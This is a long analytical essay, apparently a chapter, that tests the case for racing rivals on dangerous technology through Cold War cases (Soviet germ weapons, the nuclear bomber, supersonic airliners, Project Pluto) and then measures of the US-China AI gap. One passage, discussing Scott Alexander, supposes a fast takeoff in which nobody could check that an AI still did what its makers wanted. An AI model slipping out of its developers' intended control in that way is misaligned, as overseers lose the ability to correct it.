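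### How often the estimates are right

Four famous mistakes are a biased sample, because historians write more about forecasts that failed than about those that came true. A scholar's article in Good Authority tries to correct for this by counting both. It finds that American and British intelligence estimates about the spread of nuclear weapons were right well over 90% of the time, while those of continental European agencies were wrong half the time.

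That record is better than the cases above would suggest, but it does not make the next alarming estimate 90% likely to be true. Most countries never try to build a nuclear weapon. Suppose an analyst makes forecasts about 100 countries, and five of them build one. If the analyst always answers "no", he is right 95% of the time but misses all five. Anyone using the argument needs to know how often the agencies are right about the few countries that might build a weapon, and how accurately they predict the date.

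The record on those harder cases looks more mixed. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper on American failures to predict nuclear programs, reports that American agencies overestimated some countries' progress and underestimated others'. The agencies have more often expected too many new nuclear states than too few, largely because they paid more attention to what a country could build than to what it wanted. They seem to have improved, and the online appendix for *Learning to Predict Proliferation* tests several explanations for the improvement.

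Intentions are hard to forecast partly because they may not exist yet. The Good Authority article points out that a country's leaders may not know whether they want nuclear weapons, or how quickly. Spies cannot discover a decision that leaders have not made, and what other countries do in the meantime may influence it.

### What it costs to assume the worst

Assuming the worst sounds prudent when nobody can be sure what a rival is doing. McNamara argued in his 1967 speech that a country that relies on the threat of retaliation has to plan for the worst plausible case. Underestimating a rival is a real danger. In the 1970s and 1980s, for example, American intelligence largely missed a huge Soviet germ weapons program, which the next section describes.

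But assuming the worst can also increase our expected loss, and we can use the earlier formula to calculate by how much. With the starting numbers, building has an expected loss of 12 whatever the rival intends. Suppose we can't tell whether the rival is determined, with a 90% chance of building if we hold back, or hesitant, with a 40% chance. Holding back then has an expected loss of 18 against a determined rival and 8 against a hesitant one. Mistakenly building against a hesitant rival would therefore raise our expected loss by 4, while mistakenly holding back against a determined one would raise it by 6.

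Underestimating a rival is therefore the worse mistake here, but building is the better policy only if more than 40% of the rivals we are unsure about are determined ones. This calculation also leaves out that building may make a hesitant rival more determined, and that hurrying makes an accident with our own technology more likely.

In the missile gap, the commitment premise was true because the Soviet Union did want a large ICBM force, but the timing premise was wrong by several years. Officials could not safely have rejected the timing premise in 1958, but they could see that forecasts of the Soviet force for mid-1961 kept falling, that the agencies' estimates differed by a factor of four, and that nobody had found a missile base away from the test range. They had reason to protect their bombers and continue their own missile program. Their most useful purchase was the reconnaissance satellite,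 which narrowed the range of estimates within about a year and did not threaten the Soviet Union as a new missile would have.

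## Biological weapons after the American renunciation of 1969

Satellites could show whether the missile gap was real because missile bases are distinctive, but a biological weapons plant can look much like a vaccine plant. The United States learned the full size of the Soviet biological weapons program only when scientists who had worked in it defected.

The Soviet biological weapons program is the best historical evidence for the commitment premise, because this time the United States did hold back. It gave up its biological weapons in 1969 without asking for anything in return, destroyed them, and then agreed with the Soviet Union on a treaty banning them everywhere. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history.

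### Why Nixon gave the weapons up

The American biological weapons program began in 1943. Soon after taking office, President Nixon ordered a review of chemical and biological policy, the first in over 15 years according to the *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969). On November 25, 1969, he announced that the United States would give up biological warfare altogether, dispose of its stocks and limit its research to defense.

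Officials doubted that the weapons had much military use. Germs take days to make anyone ill, a change of wind can carry them to the wrong people, and a contagious disease can spread back to the country that released it. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter or answer an attack.

Another reason concerned poorer countries. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who pressed for the change in Washington, argued that germ weapons could give many governments a cheap way to kill on a huge scale. A country as strong as the United States had little to gain from these weapons and a lot to lose if its research showed others how to make them. The same worry lies behind the no-speed-up premise, but here it applied to every possible rival.

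None of these reasons assumed that the Soviet Union would stop too. If they were good reasons, they remained good when it cheated.

### A ban without inspectors

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only the use of biological weapons, so countries could still make them. The Soviet Union joined in 1928 but treated the protocol as a promise not to use them first, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*. Britain proposed a treaty against possessing biological weapons, and in 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its opposition. Governments began signing the Biological Weapons Convention on April 10, 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

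The Convention forbids countries to develop, produce or keep germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The same culture can therefore be legal in one laboratory and illegal in another, depending on how much there is and what it is for. Leitenberg (2014) notes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the British draft would also have banned research, but the final text did not.

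The Convention also has no inspectors. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1946 Baruch had refused to accept a veto over punishment for atomic violations, but American officials were less worried about biological weapons. They had already given up these weapons, so the treaty didn't require them to give up anything more, and they thought a country that cheated would gain little.

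### The program Moscow built

Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas interviewed many of the program's former scientists for their history, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). The Federation of American Scientists' summary of the book, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, calls the program by far the largest and most sophisticated of its kind. The Soviet leadership approved the program's expansion at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the ban.

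Much of the new work took place inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organization that secretly answered to the military. Including Biopreparat and laboratories in three ministries, the program had 40 to 50 research and production sites, plus a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants were ready for wartime production. Leitenberg estimates they could have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order.

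By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the means of spreading them. The program covered diseases of people, farm animals and crops. Its scientists also used genetic engineering to try to make germs that would overcome medical defenses, though the 1990 stockpile still consisted of older, unmodified strains.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, an explanation that Meselson found plausible in the 1980s. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team that found that most of the victims had been in a narrow band downwind of the plant at the time of the release.

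The American government had been more suspicious. It concluded that the outbreak came from a weapons facility, as New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* recounts, and in January 1984 it formally accused the Soviet Union of violating the Convention. But it did not learn how big the program was until senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain first, and Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later moved to the United States.

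After Pasechnik's defection, American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991 to close the program. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, repeatedly denied that it existed. The National Security Archive has obtained a memo on biological weapons that the Politburo member in charge of military industry sent him on May 15, 1990. Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, publicly admitted in 1992 that the program had existed and promised to end it.

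The Soviet program is very strong evidence for the argument, because it continued despite American restraint, a treaty, and better relations in the 1970s, and then under a reforming leader who was negotiating deep cuts in other weapons.

### Why Moscow went on

In the late 1960s the Soviet program was in poor shape. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) reports a Biopreparat scientist's claim that the program was so unproductive that the military command considered ending it. Soviet biology had not recovered from the decades in which the state suppressed genetics, and many generals thought nuclear weapons had made biological ones unnecessary, which was also one of Nixon's reasons for the American renunciation.

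Two men did most to rescue the Soviet weapons program. General Yefim Smirnov had run it since the 1950s and wanted to keep it going. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a gifted and well-connected chemist, feared that the Soviet Union was falling hopelessly behind in the new science of genetic engineering. Former weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that Ovchinnikov was not personally interested in weapons research but wanted influence and money for the laboratories he favored. He reportedly said that the Communist Party's leaders would pay nothing for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The remark may be apocryphal, but the leadership did issue a secret order on military biotechnology in 1971 and one on its civilian uses in 1974.

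Zilinskas believes that Ovchinnikov sought this support by telling Soviet leaders that the American military was likely to use genetic engineering to make new weapons. Smirnov probably added that the United States had only pretended to stop and had moved the work to universities and private companies. On this account, both men argued that the United States would build biological weapons anyway, when it had in fact just given them up.

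Zilinskas had to reconstruct much of this because the Soviet documents on the decision are still secret. His findings fit with ordinary institutional interest. The military liked to copy new Western technology, had plenty of money under Leonid Brezhnev, and faced little questioning from the Politburo. A large civilian industry offered cover. The ban may even have made the weapons more attractive to Soviet planners, because an enemy who believed nobody had them would not prepare a defense.

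### Did Moscow believe the Americans had stopped?

The United States disposed of its biological weapons in front of American and foreign reporters. In August 1972 it let four Soviet officials, led by the health minister, visit former weapons buildings that were becoming cancer laboratories. The minister complained that the visit was superficial. Biopreparat's scientists had to attend briefings where the secret police told them that the Americans were still developing germ weapons. Some scientists found the briefings crude, but others may well have believed them.

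Part of the evidence for this belief came from the United States. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive program. The National Security Council and the CIA did not find out until early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. During those months the Soviet leadership was deciding whether to expand its own program. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) asked whether American intelligence had been too clever.

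It is hard to tell how much harm this did. The 2012 history suggests that American deception "may have led to" the huge expansion of Soviet anthrax work, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later, Leitenberg wrote that his interviews with Soviet officials and scientists had led him to conclude that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the Convention. Both could be right, since the deception might have influenced which weapons the Soviet Union made but not whether it made any. Leitenberg also points out that Communist Party documents from 1986 to 1992 never mention the deception, though that is weak evidence about a decision made in 1971.

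The length of the Soviet program is better evidence. Soviet intelligence never found a secret American program between 1971 and 1992, and Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officials must have known the real one had closed. A mistaken belief in a secret American program could have helped start the Soviet expansion, but it can't easily explain twenty more years of work.

The Soviet case is strong but imperfect evidence for the commitment premise. It shows what one rival did when the United States gave up its biological weapons program but also sent that rival false evidence that the program continued. Some Soviet decision-makers may have thought they were responding to an American program.

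Earlier American work had also helped the Soviet program. Several scientists in that program said that an article and a book by Theodor Rosebury, a leading figure in the American wartime program, were the main reason Moscow strengthened its effort in the 1950s. In August 1967 a secret Soviet decree reviewed what looked like a successful American program and called for similar preparations. Leitenberg finds that nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed one visible in American work before 1969. Nixon's decision could not undo this, but it did stop American weapons research from giving Soviet scientists new ideas.

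### What the United States lost by not matching it

Soviet cheating shows that the rival built the weapon, but it does not by itself show that the United States should have kept its own. In the earlier formula, certainty that the rival will build makes 1 − *p* equal to zero, so building is better only if *Lm* is smaller than *Lr*. Keeping American germ weapons would therefore have been better only if they reduced the expected harm from Soviet ones.

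American germ weapons could have helped only by making Soviet leaders more afraid to attack, since they could not have destroyed the Soviet stockpile or cured the people it infected. Those leaders already had to consider American nuclear weapons. The dangers of an American germ program would also have included an accidental release like the one at Sverdlovsk and the example it set for poorer countries, which had worried Meselson.

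On this view the United States lost nothing. The Soviet Union never used its new weapons in a war. Its bombers could not have delivered them to the continental United States, apart from Alaska, and Leitenberg found no evidence for reports of a germ warhead on its long-range missiles. The weapons also gave the Soviet Union no bargaining power, because it denied having them and so could not threaten anyone with them.

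Other writers stress how dangerous the Soviet program was. Its weapons could reach Europe and China, and Zilinskas thinks every NATO country would have been poorly prepared for an attack. He drew on the opinions of scientists he interviewed, who had not seen the war plans, to work out how the Soviet Union might have used the weapons. In a limited war, it might have spread germs around ports and airfields, choosing ones that make people ill but kill few, partly to avoid provoking a nuclear reply.

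The best argument for having kept American biological weapons is that a threat to answer a germ attack in kind might have been believable, while a threat to start a nuclear war because an airfield's staff had fallen ill would not have been very convincing. But the United States still had chemical weapons for a reply short of nuclear war. Any threat would also have depended on NATO recognizing the illness as an attack, and American germ weapons would not have helped with that.

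The danger from the Soviet program was real, and the United States missed most of it. NATO needed better intelligence, along with vaccines, medicines and ways to detect an attack. The Convention allowed all of these.

Inspection would have been better still, but the Soviet Union was refusing foreign inspectors in other arms talks at the time, so the alternative to a weak treaty was probably no treaty. The weak treaty was later of some use, because American and British leaders could demand that Moscow obey a ban it had signed. Those demands failed with Gorbachev and partly succeeded after 1991. Western aid programs helped convert the Biopreparat and agriculture sites, and foreigners gained enough access to confirm that the work there was legitimate. The military laboratories stayed closed to foreigners. Russia agreed in September 1992 to admit American and British visitors, but its negotiators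 dragged out the talks until they ended in 1996.

### What outsiders can tell today

In its April 2025 compliance report, the U.S. State Department (2025) assessed that Russia still has an offensive biological weapons program and is violating the Convention. It wrote that Russia had "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet program. It cited continuing renovation at a military institute that once worked on viruses for weapons, and Russia's failure to declare its military sites. The two governments did not discuss the matter in 2024.

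Leitenberg was more cautious in 2014, writing that outsiders could not know whether the three closed military laboratories were still doing offensive work. The State Department may have secret evidence for its firmer conclusion, but new buildings and secrecy alone would not prove it, since an institute doing defensive work could have both.

Russia has withdrawn Yeltsin's admission, and since Vladimir Putin came to power its officials have maintained that the Soviet program was purely defensive. They also accuse the United States of military biological work at American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. In June 2026 the Russian Defense Ministry said that newly declassified American documents supported these claims, according to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026). The ministry cited a map of laboratories that had studied the germs that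 cause plague, anthrax and other diseases. Public health laboratories also study such germs, so the map does not show that anyone was making weapons.

The Atlantic Council's *Five things to know about the death at Russia's anti-plague laboratory* (2026) reports that an employee of a Russian plague research institute died in the autumn of 2026 and that officials gave conflicting accounts. The American government asked Moscow for more information (Knox, *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague*, 2026). Nothing in this points to weapons work, but other countries can check very little because the Convention gives them no right to send inspectors.

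### What Nixon could have known

The commitment premise held better here than in any of the earlier cases, although Nixon could not have discovered the Soviet decision because the Soviets had not yet made it. The timing premise hardly mattered, since both countries already had biological weapons. The worse-version premise was plausible, because a secret Soviet arsenal was more frightening than an openly acknowledged American one. The argument failed on the usable-lead condition, because the American government could find little use for the working program it had in 1969.

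Nixon could judge the weapons' value to the United States from American research, so his decision to renounce them did not depend on trusting Moscow. He and his advisers could also have foreseen that a treaty without inspectors would not reveal cheating, and kept up American defenses for that reason. And they could have checked whether any American agency was still telling the Soviet Union that the renunciation was a lie.

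## Weapons and aircraft that both sides gave up

The Soviet Union kept making germ weapons after the United States gave them up in 1969. But when supporters of several other Cold War projects warned that a rival was about to pull ahead, the rival either dropped the project too or finished it and gained little.

### The nuclear-powered bomber

A jet engine burns fuel to heat air, which pushes the aircraft forward as it rushes out of the back. A nuclear reactor can heat the air instead, and an aircraft with one could stay up for a week or more. A bomber could then wait in the air with its missiles, safe from a surprise attack on its base. The American military began studying the idea in May 1946.

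Protecting the crew from the reactor's radiation was the hard part, because shielding is extremely heavy. *1958*, a look back by the trade magazine Aviation Week, describes how the Air Force tested shielding between 1955 and 1957 by flying a converted bomber 47 times with a working reactor on board. The reactor, which did not power the aircraft, weighed 35,000 pounds, and the crew sat in a 12-ton compartment of lead and rubber. A second aircraft followed with a platoon of Marines, who would parachute down and guard the wreck if the bomber crashed.

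The program survived several attempts to end it. According to Waid's *History in Two*, the defense secretary canceled the first planned nuclear-powered flights in 1953 and the Pentagon dropped the bomber in 1956, but work on the engines continued both times. After Sputnik, many in Congress wanted to speed it up. President Eisenhower told them there was no urgency but authorized $150 million a year.

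On December 1, 1958, Aviation Week reported that the Soviet Union was already flying a nuclear-powered bomber near Moscow. Hundreds of American newspapers repeated the story, according to Ingenium's *Fakes that pay off*. Nine days later, Eisenhower said that no intelligence supported it. The aircraft in the article existed, but it had ordinary engines and had not yet flown. The magazine's editor later argued that whether it had flown on nuclear power was "not really the point", because the United States was falling behind. Aviation Week now accepts that its report was wrong and that it helped keep the American program funded for a few more years.

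In November 1957, American intelligence agencies admitted they had no positive evidence of Soviet research on nuclear aircraft, but judged that it was probably under way (Garthoff 2016). In eight of eleven later estimates, the Air Force added a footnote predicting faster Soviet progress than the other agencies did. Garthoff, who worked for the CIA at the time, finds that the estimates changed more in step with doubts about the American program than with the little anyone knew about the Soviet one.

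The Soviet Union did have a program, and the American flights had encouraged it. Soviet designers had studied a nuclear-powered bomber since 1952 without giving it priority. Then Soviet intelligence learned that an American flight in December 1955 had successfully tested the shielding. The flight was only research, but Soviet scientists took it as a step toward a working bomber. In November 1959 Garthoff was interpreting for Vasily Yemelyanov, who ran the Soviet agency for civilian atomic energy, and asked him privately about nuclear aircraft. Yemelyanov replied that there was a program and that "it would be foolish not to" have one.

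President Kennedy canceled the American program in March 1961. He said that after 15 years and about $1 billion, a militarily useful aircraft was still a very remote possibility. Smithsonian Magazine's *The World Wasn't Ready for Nuclear-Powered Bombers* (2025) puts the cost at about $12 billion in today's money. That summer the Soviet Union flew a test aircraft, a converted Bear bomber nicknamed the Swallow, which again carried a reactor but was not powered by it. Soviet designers could not solve the shielding problem either, and Soviet leaders canceled the program.

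American analysts took two years to conclude that the Soviet program might have ended. In November 1961 the Soviet defense minister and the head of military intelligence proposed keeping American fears alive by spreading a false story that their country had designed a nuclear bomber based on the same aircraft that Aviation Week had written about. Garthoff found no sign that anyone carried out the plan.

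### Supersonic airliners

In the early 1960s Britain and France were developing Concorde, an airliner that would fly at twice the speed of sound, and the Soviet Union was planning a similar one, the Tu-144. In June 1963, soon after Pan American announced options on six Concordes, Kennedy committed the American government to paying for a faster airliner. *The Supersonic Transport*, a case history from the 1970s, reports that officials feared for American prestige, exports and the aircraft industry. It compares the decision to the arms race because those officials seemed to realize that the technology was premature but saw no way out of the competition.

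The rivals in this case were mostly allies, and the danger was milder than in the other cases. An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave that people hear as an explosion across a strip of ground tens of miles wide. In 1964 the government tested public tolerance of these sonic booms by subjecting Oklahoma City to eight a day for five months. At the end, only 73% of the residents polled thought they could learn to live with them, and the test booms were weaker than those the final American design would have made. Scientists later worried that exhaust from a large fleet would damage the ozone layer.

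Kennedy had named three grounds for stopping or redirecting the project: technical failure, poor economics, or sonic booms that the public would not accept. By 1969 all three applied. The design had grown from 350,000 pounds to 750,000, and government reviewers doubted that the aircraft could compete with ordinary jets. One panel also reported that the foreign threat was not materializing, since Concorde looked too noisy and too expensive to run. A second review, by outside experts under the physicist Richard Garwin, recommended ending the contracts. President Nixon went ahead anyway, saying he wanted the United States to keep leading the world in air transport.

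So this project had the kind of checkpoints that the Manhattan Project lacked, and they didn't stop it. The government agency in charge, the manufacturer Boeing and its home-state senators all wanted to continue, and Nixon could overrule his reviewers and keep their reports confidential. He had less control over Congress once scientists and environmental groups had made the airliner a national issue. The Senate voted against more money in December 1970 and again, by 51 to 46, in March 1971. The House tried to revive the project in May. Nixon's *Statement About House Approval of Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program* praised that vote for protecting skilled jobs and technological leadership, and did not mention Concorde or the Tu-144. The Senate rejected the funding by 58 to 37, according to The Press' *S.S.T. Vote* (1971). By then the government had spent nearly $1 billion on the project.

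The rivals finished first but gained little from it. A Tu-144 broke up at the Paris Air Show in June 1973, killing six crew members and eight people on the ground. Invention & Technology's *The Other SSTs* records that the aircraft began carrying passengers in November 1977 and that the Soviet Union withdrew it soon after a fatal fire less than a year later. Concorde flew passengers from 1976 to 2003 and brought Britain and France considerable prestige. But Pan American gave up its options, only the two countries' national airlines operated a fleet, and the governments never recovered their development costs.

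George Eads, an economist who testified against the American airliner, reminded Congress that a British jet airliner, the Comet, had prompted similar calls for American government money after the Second World War. The Comet entered service first, but it was expensive to run and several broke up in the air. American manufacturers later introduced better jets and took most of the market.

### Radiological weapons

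A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, to injure people or make a place unusable. The idea is older than the atomic bomb. Robert Heinlein published a story about deadly radioactive dust in 1941, and in the same year a committee of American scientists listed scattering such material from aircraft as a possible military use of fission.

*Death Dust*, by Potter, Bidgood and colleagues, covers the radiological weapons programs of five countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union. Between 1949 and 1952, the US Army ran dozens of tests in Utah that scattered radioactive tantalum over open ground. Soviet engineers tested rocket warheads designed to spray radioactive liquid.

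The weapon was hard to stockpile because material radioactive enough to be dangerous usually decays quickly. The tantalum used in Utah loses half its radioactivity in about 115 days, which leaves roughly a ninth after a year. Replacing it takes up reactors that could be making plutonium. The people who load and carry the weapon need protection from it, while enemy soldiers who walk through the contaminated area may not fall ill for days and could keep fighting in the meantime. Several countries concluded that it was a weapon of mass disruption rather than mass destruction, as a reviewer quoted on Abbey's page for *Death Dust* puts it.

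Both superpowers also had nuclear weapons, which were better than radiological ones because they destroyed the target at once. A hydrogen bomb exploded near the ground would also contaminate a huge area. The reasons for the Soviet decision are harder to establish than the American ones, but Soviet planners faced the same physics and had the same alternative. In 1979, long after their early programs had ended, the two countries jointly proposed a treaty banning radiological weapons, but the negotiations in Geneva never produced one.

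### A cruise missile that came back

A missile has no crew to shield from radiation, so it avoids the worst problem of the nuclear-powered bomber. In 1957 the United States began Project Pluto, an attempt to build a nuclear engine for a cruise missile. The engine was a ramjet, in which the missile's speed forces air in at the front. A reactor heats the air, which expands and shoots out of the back. The missile would have flown low at about three times the speed of sound, dropping hydrogen bombs on one target after another.

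In May 1964, a full-scale version of the engine ran successfully for about five minutes on a test stand in Nevada, but the Pentagon canceled the project that July. Ballistic missiles could reach the same targets in half an hour, while Pluto's missile would have spread noise and radiation over any friendly country on its route, and nobody had found a safe place to test one in flight. Some officials also thought the missile too provocative. Contrary to the usual argument, they thought building it might lead the Soviet Union to build its own, and the United States had no defense against such a weapon.

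In March 2018 Russian president Vladimir Putin announced a nuclear-powered cruise missile, later named Burevestnik, and presented it as an answer to American missile defenses. Russia had carried out at least 13 early tests by 2019, of which only two were even partly successful by Western assessments, according to The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026). In August 2019 an explosion at a test site in northern Russia, which analysts commonly link to the missile, killed five employees of the state nuclear company, and two more people died later.

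Russia kept working on its nuclear-powered missile, the Burevestnik. *Russia Resumes Burevestnik Testing* (Lewis, 2021) reported signs in satellite images that it was preparing another launch. Putin said in October 2023 that a test had succeeded, though many Western experts were skeptical of the missile (Associated Press, *Russia tested nuclear-powered missile with global range, Putin says*, 2023). In October 2025 Russia's top general told Putin that the missile had flown 14,000 kilometers in about 15 hours. The Defense Ministry released no footage of the flight, but Putin declared testing complete and ordered preparations for deployment. Testing apparently was not complete, because in August 2026 the aircraft and ships that usually support the tests gathered around the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya.

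Brumfiel and Jin (2026) report in *Russia's nuclear-powered 'Skyfall' missile is dirty and dangerous* that MIT researchers think they have worked out how the missile flies. One analyst told Brumfiel and Jin that the missile was "almost certainly a terrible idea" but not an impossible one.

If the Russian figures are right, the missile flew at about 930 kilometers an hour, roughly the speed of an airliner. Its range would let it go around radars and approach from an unexpected direction. But it would arrive many hours after a ballistic missile, and fighters could shoot it down if anyone spotted it. Russia already has enough missiles to overwhelm American defenses and destroy the United States. Experts cited by The Insider think Burevestnik currently threatens Russians more than anyone else.

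If an American official had predicted in 1964 that Moscow would build such a missile anyway, the prediction would have taken about 60 years to come true. The United States does not seem to have lost anything in that time by not having one.

### Why the projects ended

| | Poor performance | Cost | Danger to the owner | Better substitute | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear bomber | Shielding too heavy | About $1 billion, with no usable aircraft | Radiation, especially in a crash | Ballistic missiles | None |
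| American supersonic airliner | Too heavy and too loud | Nearly $1 billion, with poor prospects of profit | Sonic booms, possible ozone damage | Ordinary jets | None |
| Radiological weapons | Slow to act, quick to decay | Reactor time | Risky to handle | Nuclear weapons | Proposed long afterwards, never concluded |
| Pluto | The engine worked | A minor factor | Radiation over friendly countries | Ballistic missiles | None |

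No agreement ended any of these projects, and a better substitute helped to end each one. This is encouraging in one way, since a country can stop without trusting its rival. But these cases provide no evidence about whether rivals can agree to give up a weapon they both want.

Some of the reasons for giving up a weapon apply to both sides. A nuclear-powered bomber needed heavy lead shielding whether the Americans or the Soviets built it. Officials in Washington could have learned more about the Soviet bomber from their own engineers' troubles than from the intelligence estimates. Rotblat reasoned this way at Los Alamos when he judged the Germans' chances of building an atomic bomb by the effort it required of the Americans.

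Whether a substitute is good enough depends largely on who is judging. The American government considered Pluto unnecessary because it expected ballistic missiles to reach their targets. A Russian government worried about future missile defenses may decide that ballistic missiles are not enough, even if its worry is exaggerated. The Soviet Union also built germ weapons, even though its nuclear weapons should have made them unnecessary, as they did for the United States.

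### The objection that these were all duds

A supporter of the argument can reply that both sides dropped these projects because they were useless, so the cases show only that countries give up weapons that don't work. Neither side needed an agreement to abandon a nuclear-powered bomber that couldn't carry its own shielding. The atomic bomb did work, so countries that wanted one and could build it had no such technical reason to give it up.

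Much of this is right. The sample contains only projects that ended badly, so we can't use it to estimate how often rivals abandon dangerous technologies in general. It also gives no reason to expect a rival to abandon something that is already proving useful, as AI is. Pluto is a partial exception, because its engine worked and the Pentagon still decided the weapon wasn't worth having.

But nobody knew at the start that these projects would turn out to be failures. In 1958 the supporters of the nuclear bomber were as sure of its importance as Teller had been of the hydrogen bomb's, and they too warned that a rival was about to get there first. Such a warning is therefore very weak evidence that a technology is worth building.

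The earlier formula can take this into account. With its starting numbers, building reduces the expected loss from 18 to 12, a gain of 6, if the technology works. Suppose it has only a 10% chance of working, and the project costs 1 in the same units either way. Building then gains 0.6 on average and costs 1, so holding back is better. If a test costing 0.1 could show whether the technology works, testing first and building only after a good result would yield an average net gain of 0.1 × (6 − 1) − 0.1 = 0.4. Testing first is therefore the best of the three choices, provided that it doesn't take too long or prompt the rival to start, as the American reactor flights did.

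### Are most technologies races at all?

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander makes a broader case. Besides electricity, he points to cars and computers, whose pioneers got rich without changing the balance of power between countries. Followers caught up, and some of the most successful companies started much later.

Alexander grants that nuclear weapons were different, because a country either has them or does not, with no slightly worse version in between. Most technologies are more like the stealth bomber. When the United States built it, other countries still had aircraft that were only somewhat easier to detect. He expects AI to follow this pattern. A country two years behind would have somewhat worse AI rather than none, and could advance by copying or stealing.

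Alexander allows an exception for a "fast takeoff", in which an AI improves itself so quickly that a six-month lead becomes overwhelming overnight. He thinks this unlikely while progress depends so heavily on computing power. If it did happen, he adds, nobody would have time to check that the AI still did what its makers wanted, so winning the race would be no comfort. He accuses many people who talk about a race of inconsistently treating AI as an ordinary technology when someone raises its dangers and as a decisive one when someone proposes to slow down.

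The American nuclear monopoly supports his argument more than he claims. Even though a country either has the bomb or lacks it, the United States got very little from Stalin in the four years when it alone had one.

Alexander's argument is weakest for cases between an ordinary technology and an overnight takeoff. Suppose two countries are six months apart, and AI doubles the speed of AI research once it reaches a certain level. In the six months before its rival reaches that level, the leader does work that would have taken twelve months at the old pace. The rival is still only six months behind, but the gap between their systems' capabilities has doubled. Several further doublings could make that gap dangerous without an overnight takeoff. Alexander concedes in passing that a gradual lead can also matter if a war breaks out before the follower catches up.

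### What officials could have known

The commitment and timing premises held best for the supersonic airliners, which two rivals did build first. The usable-lead condition failed, and Nixon had received a report with that conclusion before he decided to continue the American program.

The commitment premise was half true for the nuclear bomber, because the Soviet Union had a program but was willing to drop it. In 1959 John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told Congress that he knew of nobody in the government with dependable information about the Soviet program. American officials did have more than a decade of results from their own laboratories, and a growing force of ballistic missiles that would do the bomber's job whether or not the Soviet bomber ever flew.

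## How far Chinese AI is behind American AI, and whether China is racing

American officials can learn far more about Chinese AI than their predecessors could about the Soviet nuclear bomber. Most of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and test them. Even so, estimates made in 2026 of how far China trails the United States range from a few weeks to a year.

The American lead used to be longer. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, some experts thought the United States was at least three years ahead, according to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026). The gap shrank to months after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and in July 2026 it seemed for the first time to be only weeks. By December, one of the most popular rankings showed the United States well ahead again.

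### What each measure hides

Many news reports give the gap as the percentage by which the best Chinese score falls short of the best American one. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a figure of about 3% by October. This later reading in the same series followed DeepSeek's release of its V4.1 Flash model in September.

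The percentage gap between two models' scores depends heavily on how hard the tests are. In April 2026 CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both models scored 96% on one mathematics contest. On a test of abstract reasoning, DeepSeek scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. On a private test that involves rewriting programs in a different programming language, the scores were 44% and 78%. Averaging mostly easy tests therefore produces a small gap, because both models score near the maximum on them.

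Head-to-head votes don't have this ceiling. On the website Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one, and the site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. Stanford University's AI Index used such ratings to report that the best American model led by 2.7% in March 2026, which Caixin Global (2026) described as near parity.

But these ratings have no natural zero, so a percentage difference between them means little. Suppose the leader has a rating of 1,500 and its rival 1,460, a difference of 2.7%. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut the difference to 1.6%, but the leader would still be 40 points ahead, which on the usual scale means that voters prefer its answer about 56% of the time.

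Voters also judge short answers, which are weak evidence of whether a model can work alone for a day. In July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model, which beat every American model in a vote on web page design. But the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did better than K3 on most of the 35 tests that Moonshot chose to publish.

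CAISI tries to avoid these problems by estimating an ability *θ* for each model and a difficulty *δ* for each task. It assumes that a model solves a task with probability 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*)) and finds the values that best fit all the results. It then checks when an American model first had the same ability as the Chinese one. By this method, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about level with GPT-5, which was eight months older.

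On the tests DeepSeek reported, the same model looked only two months behind. CAISI is part of a government with a stake in the result, but it committed to its tests in advance and included two that were not public. That makes its figure more convincing than DeepSeek's, since developers can choose flattering tests or train for them.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that OpenAI used about 16 times as much computing power to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out three months later. The GPT-5 estimate is speculative. A large difference in computing power can go with a small difference in ability, because better methods get more out of each chip. But chips also determine how many copies of a model a country can run and how fast, so a country that could run ten times as many copies as its rival would have a large advantage even if their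 models were equally good.

### Turning scores into months

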